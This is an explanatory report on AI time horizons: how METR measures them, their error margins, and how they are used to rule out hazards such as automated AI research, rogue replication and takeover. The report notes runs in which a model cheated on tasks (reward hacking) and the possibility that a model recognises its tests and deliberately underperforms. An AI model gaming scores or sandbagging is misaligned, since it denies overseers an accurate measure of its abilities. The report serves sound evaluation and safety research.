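# Linking AI time-horizon bands to specific risks: automated AI research, replication, cyber campaigns and biological weapons

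## What a time horizon measures and how it divides into bands

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the working time a skilled person needs for the same task. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025.

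Time horizons are expressed in hours of human work, which are easy to picture, and their use has spread from research into policy. Some evaluators, researchers and policy writers now use horizons, or propose to use them, as a sign that an AI is close to being able to automate AI research, copy itself without human help, run a long hacking campaign or help someone make a biological weapon. For example, a law might place light duties on models that can complete an hour of human work and heavy duties on models that can complete a month of it. Whether such a law makes sense depends first on how the horizon is measured.

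### From timed tasks to a curve

Measuring a time horizon starts with a set of tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives writing a function and training a classifier as typical examples. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The original suite had 170 tasks. METR enlarged it in January 2026, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

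METR then times people doing the tasks. According to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The professionals may search the web but generally may not use AI assistants. About four people attempt a typical task, and the task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. If two people need 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and instead uses a time supplied by an expert.

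AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop in which it acts. METR runs each agent six times per task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the work. The calculation does not include how long the agent takes.

Last comes a logistic regression, which relates the chance of success, p, to the human completion time, t:

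ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 4 when it succeeds 80% of the time. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope β is how much the logarithm of the odds drops each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

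If a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, its odds of success are 1 on an 8-hour task and 4 on a 2-hour task. These lengths are two doublings apart, so each doubling of task length halves the odds, and the odds on a task of t hours are 8/t. On a 40-hour task, the odds are 8/40, or 0.2, and the chance of success is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. On a one-hour task, the odds are 8 and the chance of success is about 89%.

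The 50% horizon alone does not determine those figures. Suppose another model also has a 50% horizon of 8 hours but an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Its curve is flatter, so it fails more one-hour tasks (a fifth, compared with a ninth for the model above) but completes more 40-hour tasks (about 25%).

### The four boundaries

A band is a range of time horizons to which the same rule or argument applies. This report sets the boundaries at an hour, a workday, a work week and a work month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses the same lengths for the day, week and month and adds a work year of 2,000 hours.

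| Boundary | Human completion time | Doublings above the previous boundary | Success rate at that length for a model with odds 8/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 hour | – | 89% |
| Workday | 8 hours | 3.0 | 50% |
| Work week | 40 hours | 2.3 | 17% |
| Work month | about 167 hours | 2.1 | 5% |

The 8-hour and 40-hour boundaries correspond to a working day and a working week. Their appeal is that legislators can picture them, but nothing in the measurements suggests that a model's abilities change in kind at either one.

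A model's band also depends on the success rate used to measure its horizon. At a 50% success rate, the model in the table is exactly at the workday boundary. At 80% its horizon is 2 hours, well inside the band below. At 98% the formula gives about 10 minutes, which is under the lowest boundary. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's first results. If a rule names a band but no success rate, how strict it is remains mostly undecided.

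### Where public models stand

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, so in 20 months public models went from the lowest boundary to well past the workday, into the band that ends at a work week.

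In the press, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a description of the same update that rounded the figure up to about a work week. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three workdays. At the current pace, models would reach a 40-hour week in about two months, after another 0.6 of a doubling, and a work month seven or eight months later, around September 2027. METR's original projection, with a doubling time of six to seven months, put the work month in 2030.

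However, the two ends of the comparison rest on different tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the enlarged suite. That is why the later horizon uses new tasks, for which the human completion times are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. A rise from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, which fits a trend that has sped up from the original rate to the latest one, but the change of tasks could account for part of the rise.

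Long horizons are hard to measure, and more effort only partly removes the difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, explains that measuring a horizon of a given length precisely takes many tasks of about that length that the model passes about half the time. When each task takes a week, paying several people to attempt every one becomes impractical, and realistic work of that size often needs a person to grade it. Figures for higher bands therefore depend more on estimates of how long the work would take.

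### How precise the figure is

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, described the method's limits in a January 2026 METR note, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. The model's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate falls between an hour and a workday, but the interval extends to about two and a half workdays. Kwa could not say whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals for earlier models extended roughly a factor of two in each direction, and they widened as fewer tasks were hard enough for newer models to fail. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks, but Kwa still saw little point in caring whether a new model beats the previous best by 10% or by 20%.

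Those intervals come from resampling the data, with each human completion time treated as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, included the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by only 14%. Systematic error is a bigger worry, because a bias as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

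If errors of that size carried over to the new tasks, the 27-hour figure could represent anything from 12 to 62 hours, a range that crosses the work-week boundary. Counting failed attempts would by itself move the figure to between 35 and 40 hours, so the same model could land at the edge of the next band depending on who counts as a successful worker.

The estimated pace of growth is much steadier. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their ratios. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it shifts the date on which models cross a boundary by only a little over four months. The pace itself could be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the stronger workers, because human completion times would then be too short at the long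 end of the scale. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. Kwa reports a related concern from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Common misreadings

A 27-hour horizon means that a model can replace about 27 hours of one person's work, with a 50% success rate. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of the work must also be connected. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could do them in parallel. Its prototypical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers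 the earlier fixes.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. For 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, all the runs ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests, and how much a model helps someone with bad intentions depends a good deal on which tasks that person needs done.

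The curve of success against task length also cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to go wrong as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed METR's individual runs to investigate this. Repeated runs of the same task can answer the question, but only under assumptions that the data do not confirm, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

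A manager cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon, and assuming otherwise is the misreading that matters most in practice. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, which for the model in the table meant tasks of about 10 minutes. Even that figure extrapolates the curve further than the data support. METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two parameters, and a credible 99% horizon would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI takes over. The model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

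The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. METR rates them on sixteen "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the average score as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. The people whose completion times METR uses were new to each task. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would usually be quicker. Horizons in other kinds of work can differ by orders of magnitude, and the newest models still do worse than people on tasks that call for judgment.

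How much all this matters in an actual company is uncertain. Faisal reports one estimate, which the author and investor Ramez Naam calculated from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives values 33 and 41 times as high. This is only one investor's estimate, and the adjustments behind it could be wrong. But a gap that large is roughly the difference between an hour and a work week, so the choice between benchmark tasks and real ones can affect a model's band more than any of the statistical errors above.

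### Equal ratios of length, unequal steps in ability

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two advances would be equal if each doubling of human completion time made a task harder for an AI by a fixed amount, as in METR's formula. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

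The method comes from school testing, where statisticians estimate pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Each AI gets an ability score, and each task gets a difficulty score that depends on which AIs solve it. A curve that can bend but never turn downward then relates difficulty to human completion time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task in this suite is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

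The bend improves prediction as well as fit. Nguyen and Fithian set aside a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted their models to the rest and predicted the results on the omitted families. Their estimates beat the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

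The band boundaries mostly avoid this problem, because all four lie above 30 minutes and the flat stretch falls entirely within the lowest band. Boundaries at 5 and 20 minutes would have separated models of nearly equal ability. The three doublings between an hour and a workday do appear to be steps of similar size.

After rescaling, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's figure may therefore work better as a general score of software ability, expressed in minutes, than as a literal statement about task length. A regulator could use an ability score directly and avoid the problem of unequal steps, but the unit would mean nothing to most people.

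The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, so the boundaries at a work week (40 hours) and a work month (167 hours) both lie past the end of the fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and the curve could flatten or steepen there. If difficulty levels off between 40 and 167 hours, a model that reaches the work week could reach the work month almost immediately, and duties meant to tighten in stages would take effect at nearly the same time. If difficulty instead rises steeply, models would stay below the work month long after the date projected from today's trend. Kwa adds that the meaning of such a long horizon is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a human, while most projects that take a person months involve other people. A month-long horizon might describe an AI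 that matches an employee who has a manager, or one that needs no manager.

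## The argument from task length to danger

A time horizon measures ability at test tasks, mostly in software. Getting from there to a claim about self-copying AIs or biological weapons takes an argument with four premises:

1. The harmful activity consists of work that has a human completion time.
2. Success on test tasks carries over to that work.
3. The length of the work is the bottleneck, rather than materials, access, secrecy or luck.
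4. The AI does the work without skilled human help.

If all four premises are true, an AI becomes dangerous roughly when its horizon reaches the length of the harmful work. That point is the hazard horizon. Each premise has clear exceptions, and how much they matter depends on whether someone is using a horizon to show that a hazard is absent or present.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a hazard means treating a short horizon as evidence that it is absent, while ruling one in means treating a long horizon as evidence that it is present. Ruling out is easier, just as it is easier to show that a car has too little fuel for a trip than to show that a car with enough fuel won't break down on the way.

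An evaluator can rule out a hazard by showing that the task it depends on is too long for the AI to complete, but concluding that the AI poses the hazard requires showing that neither task length nor any other obstacle would stop it.

| Premise | What ruling out requires | What ruling in requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | At least one essential piece of the work is too long for the AI | Every essential piece is short enough |
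| Carry-over from tests | The AI does no better on the harmful work than on the tests | The AI does no worse |
| Length as the bottleneck | Length is one obstacle, perhaps among several | Length is the only obstacle |
| No skilled help | Nobody else does the long pieces | Nothing, since an AI that can do the whole job alone doesn't need a helper |

Even if a harmful project is too long for an AI to complete alone, a skilled person could do the long parts and leave the short ones to the AI.

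Errors are also easier to handle when an evaluator is trying to rule a hazard out. The evaluator can take the top of the confidence interval and assume that growth is fast and that the AI does as well in the world as in the tests. If the horizon still falls short, the conclusion holds no matter how much these choices overestimate the AI. To rule a hazard in, the evaluator has to know how large the errors are.

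### Work that is hard to time

Suppose a fraudster wants 100,000 personalised scam emails, each of which would take a person 10 minutes. Together they would take about 16,700 hours of human work, or more than eight work years. But under METR's rule for work that people could split up, this is a 10-minute task done 100,000 times. An AI with a 10-minute horizon could write about half of the emails.

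The best reply is to time the longest piece that people could not divide among themselves. That works reasonably well for a research project or a break-in, where each step depends on what was learned in earlier ones. It works less well for activities no person has done, such as keeping copies of oneself running on rented servers while the authorities try to shut them down. An evaluator then has to estimate how long people take to do ordinary jobs that resemble parts of the activity. Even a good estimate helps only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend plotting AI difficulty against human time whenever someone builds a horizon from a new kind of task.

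### How well test results carry over

Most of the evidence suggests that AI agents do worse on real work than on tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

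According to the GPT-5 system card (the safety document released with the model), OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 20 problems that had delayed its own research and engineering, each of which took a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5 solved 2%. For a rough comparison, METR's curve for GPT-5 gives a success rate of 80% on 26-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies about 26% on an eight-hour task and 12% on a 24-hour one. The problems may have been even longer, so length could explain part of the shortfall.

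Newer models still have the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful, though the best recent models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks in a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Ramez Naam thinks the gap at OpenAI and Google is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

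A gap in this direction makes it harder to rule a risk in and easier to rule it out. Ruling a risk out is harder when a test understates what an AI could do. For example, a maintainer may reject untidy code that would still serve an intruder, who needs it to work only once. A test can also understate an AI's ability by using a poor scaffold. When METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in a scaffold from OpenAI's own coding tool, the estimated horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. Since scaffolds can differ that much, another might give a longer horizon than METR's did. The best remedy is to try several scaffolds, as METR did, and leave a margin for a better one that nobody has built yet.

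### Obstacles other than length

Automated AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without computing power limiting it. Davidson thinks this refutes the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, though one could still appear later. If it does, even an AI that can do research tasks of any length may not speed research up very much. This possibility weakens only the case for ruling the hazard in, because an extra obstacle makes the hazard more remote.

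Luck is a harder case because it can help the AI, which may need to succeed only once to cause harm. The model from the previous section has an 8-hour horizon and a 17% chance of completing a 40-hour task. If it made ten independent attempts, it would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. An 8-hour horizon would then be weak evidence that the model couldn't complete a 40-hour task.

This objection is weakened by the fact that a model that fails a task once tends to keep failing it, and that failed attempts cost money and may alert defenders. The real chance is therefore somewhere between 17% and 84%, depending on the activity. Still, the example shows why ruling out a danger requires the harmful work to take much longer than the model's time horizon. By the same formula, that model's chance of success in a single attempt drops below 1% only when tasks reach about 800 hours, or nearly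 five work months.

### Skilled human help

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for models that could help novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. It also prepared for the possibility that the model could help experts. GPT-5's time horizon was then a little over two hours.

A biological weapon would take far longer than two hours to make, but the person in the laboratory could do the long work and ask the model questions that take minutes to answer. The model's horizon therefore doesn't limit what the person can do with its help. This is a serious objection because it means the horizon can't be used to rule the risk out or to rule it in.

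The reply is to use the argument only for hazards that involve no skilled person. METR largely does this. It applied the argument to autonomous replication, which excludes human help by definition, and left biological weapons and other misuse out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment. But it also applied the argument to automated AI research, where human researchers are still involved, so it had to argue separately about how much of their time an AI could save.

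### The assessment of GPT-5

In 2025, METR used time horizons to rule out hazards for two OpenAI models, the first of which was GPT-5. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tentatively concluded after three weeks of work that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast or to be capable of "rogue replication", METR's term for autonomous replication. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development.

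METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had reached 1 hour 30 minutes. METR considered GPT-5's abilities far from sufficient for the hazards. It also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed because of real limits in the model, so the task suite could still measure some improvement.

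Both hazards can arise inside a company before it releases a model. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it got access to GPT-5. It therefore wanted its conclusions to cover later models too, and expected them to hold for a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement multiplied the time horizon by 1.5, and another of the same size would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The assurance was partly circular because it covered future models only as long as they were not much better, with no indication of how long that would be. METR acknowledged the circularity in its next assessment and set a period of six months instead.

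### The 20-hour ceiling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months, and asked whether that would be enough for a tenfold research speed-up or for rogue replication. METR reasoned that if both were out of reach, the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems overpower the world's governments, was probably low.

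METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons the figure might be too low. Reviewers had marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model had cheated, and seven tasks appeared to be faulty. Counting those runs as successes and excluding those tasks roughly doubled the horizon.

| Estimate | 50% horizon | Multiple of the measured value |
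|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2 h 42 min | 1.0 |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | 1.3 |
| Counting cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min | 1.9 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 5 h 50 min | 2.2 |
| Pessimistic projection for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Rounded ceiling | 20 h | 7.4 |

METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a plausible current horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models, which METR used to project future horizons. It started the projections 60 days early, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house. For each future date, it chose the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its ceiling.

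METR made clear that the projection excludes sudden breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power. The listed checks also don't cover errors in the human completion times. An error by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible would raise the projection to about 31 hours.

### Why METR judged 20 hours too short

A model at the ceiling would fail tasks longer than 20 hours at least half the time. METR's examples of such tasks include rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and setting up servers that keep a language model running through hardware failures. A self-sustaining AI would probably have to do something like the server job. METR had working versions of very few tasks this long. It ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two of them, a stargazing program and a text adventure game, and the model failed all five attempts at each.

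METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 5 hours if the 50% horizon reached the ceiling. Even then, agents would fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks such as building an expert player for a new board game.

That failure rate makes a tenfold research speed-up hard to achieve. Suppose a piece of code takes a researcher ten hours to write and an AI writes it instantly. If the researcher spends one hour checking and correcting it, the work goes ten times as fast. If that takes two hours, it goes five times as fast. METR expects checking to take more than a tenth of the writing time in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need nearly complete automation with very little oversight. Failures reduce the gain further. If the researcher spends one hour checking the code and two hours redoing a fifth of the work by hand, the speed-up is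 only about 3.3 times.

Rogue replication would be difficult for other reasons. The AI would have to obtain money and computers and keep them while police and fraud-prevention teams tried to stop it. METR expected this to require much more complex operations than its test tasks, and much greater reliability. An operation with ten essential steps, each with an 80% chance of success and no way to recover from a failure, would succeed about 11% of the time.

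None of this establishes how long a horizon either hazard would require. METR made a judgment, and an important part of its case was that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in the world. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as a rough upper bound on real ability. If the gap between benchmark and real-world performance narrowed, the same 20-hour horizon would be less reassuring.

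The assessment also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also gave METR confidential information supporting the 20-hour ceiling. The assurances matter because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise its tests. It found no sign of deliberate failure in 81 transcripts, but called this evidence weak.

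METR also had little time. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and METR sent OpenAI a draft two days later. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### After models passed the ceiling

METR's worst-case projection turned out to be less pessimistic than it looked. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March 2026, METR had measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That was within an hour and a half of the worst case, a month before the projected date, although METR had made the projection only for OpenAI's models.

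Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval was already more than three times the 20-hour ceiling, so the measurement could no longer show that the best models were below the ceiling, even if they were.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, but they used a different task suite from METR's a year earlier, so nobody can say exactly when models passed 20 hours on METR's earlier scale. At the current doubling time, going from 20 hours to 27 takes about a month and a half. Errors in the human completion times could mean that the true figure is still below 20, but evaluators would need to be confident of that to rule out the two hazards, and the data don't justify that confidence. They therefore can't use METR's 2025 method to rule out the hazards for the best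 models. They could try a higher ceiling, such as a work month, but would need a new argument that a month is too short for either hazard, and tests long enough to show that models are below that ceiling.

Crossing the 20-hour ceiling does not mean that the hazards are now present. The ceiling came from a forecast of what OpenAI's models might be able to do by spring 2026. METR judged that level to be safe but never claimed that anything above it was dangerous. Its arguments about checking time and reliability are not specific to 20 hours and may still apply to a model with a 27-hour time horizon. Crossing the ceiling removes one reason to think the hazards are absent, but finding out whether they are present requires looking for them more directly.

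METR has started to do so for AI research. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR spent ten business days testing the model on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

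Models may cross an early-warning threshold while the catastrophic risk they pose is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was part of a wider investigation with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the investigation's results, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. This figure estimates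 overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the tenfold speed-up of individual researchers that METR was trying to rule out in 2025.

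## How long a task an AI must manage to automate AI research

People use the phrase "automated AI research" for different milestones, including a tenfold speed-up of researchers and a doubling of overall progress. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown research centre CSET, uses a much looser definition that includes any use of AI that accelerates AI research, so an AI with a time horizon of minutes could qualify.

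### What people mean by automated research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as an AI that, with people directing it, can do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This suggests a time horizon of perhaps 20 to 30 hours, but the definition doesn't include a success rate. It also allows a lot of human help, and in the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR's agents work alone, so a research intern could have a much shorter horizon on METR's scale. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, but gives no task length for it.

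Replacing a company's programmers is the milestone most closely tied to a time horizon. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the term Automated Coder for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the group's scenario *AI 2027*, cut his median estimate of the 80%-success horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If these are work years of 2,000 hours, even one year is twelve times the work-month boundary.

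METR judged a 20-hour time horizon too short for a tenfold researcher uplift but did not say what length would be enough. This uplift is also more demanding than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they read, talk, think and code ten times as fast. Having ten times as many colleagues would help much less. According to Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about an Anthropic model, an AI that did 90% of the work would also help much less than a tenfold uplift.

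Some early arguments about time horizons concerned AI that accelerates research, the weaker kind of help. In 2025, Benjamin Todd expected AI to be close to accelerating AI research once it could complete several-week research-engineering tasks. He pictured each researcher then having ten digital engineers, which he thought could more than double the field's productivity.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not how fast researchers work. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. The threshold doesn't mention task length.

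Full automation has several definitions, and the two given here do not include a time horizon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A METR model described below uses 99% automation of AI research and development.

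### From a required horizon to a date

The simplest way to forecast automated coding is to count how many times the horizon must double and multiply by the doubling time. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. By METR's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, or nearly 7 hours. Growing from there to a work year of 2,000 hours would require 8.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take until May 2029.

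However, the doubling time may change. The table starts from the same November figures, with each doubling taking 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Each 10% quicker | Constant | Each 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 4.6 | January 2028 | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 8.2 | August 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
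| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 9.8 | October 2028 | October 2029 | July 2031 |

If the doubling time stays constant, requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon multiplies the requirement by 36 but delays the date by only a year and a half. Changes in the doubling time matter more as the requirement gets longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total, so the horizon passes every finite length by November 2029.

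An AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it began to fail and they did not. Growth in the horizon would have to speed up at some point to get there, but the data give little indication of when. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. According to METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, changing this one parameter can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

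The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizons on these two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or about 20 months of progress at the current doubling time. A required horizon of "one year" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of task it refers to.

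### How the forecasts changed

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over coding around the start of 2027. Its timing came from Kokotajlo's forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The group's timelines model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model. By August 2026 the group judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

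The group's later AI Futures Model converts the required horizon into a required level of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It then projects when a company will reach that level, allowing for AI's own help with the research, rather than extrapolating the horizon directly over time. In the April update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. At four months per doubling, cutting the required horizon from three years to one brings the date forward by only about six months, so most of Kokotajlo's change probably had other causes.

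Four months later, the group had largely lost confidence in the required horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the required level, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave coding uplift the most weight.

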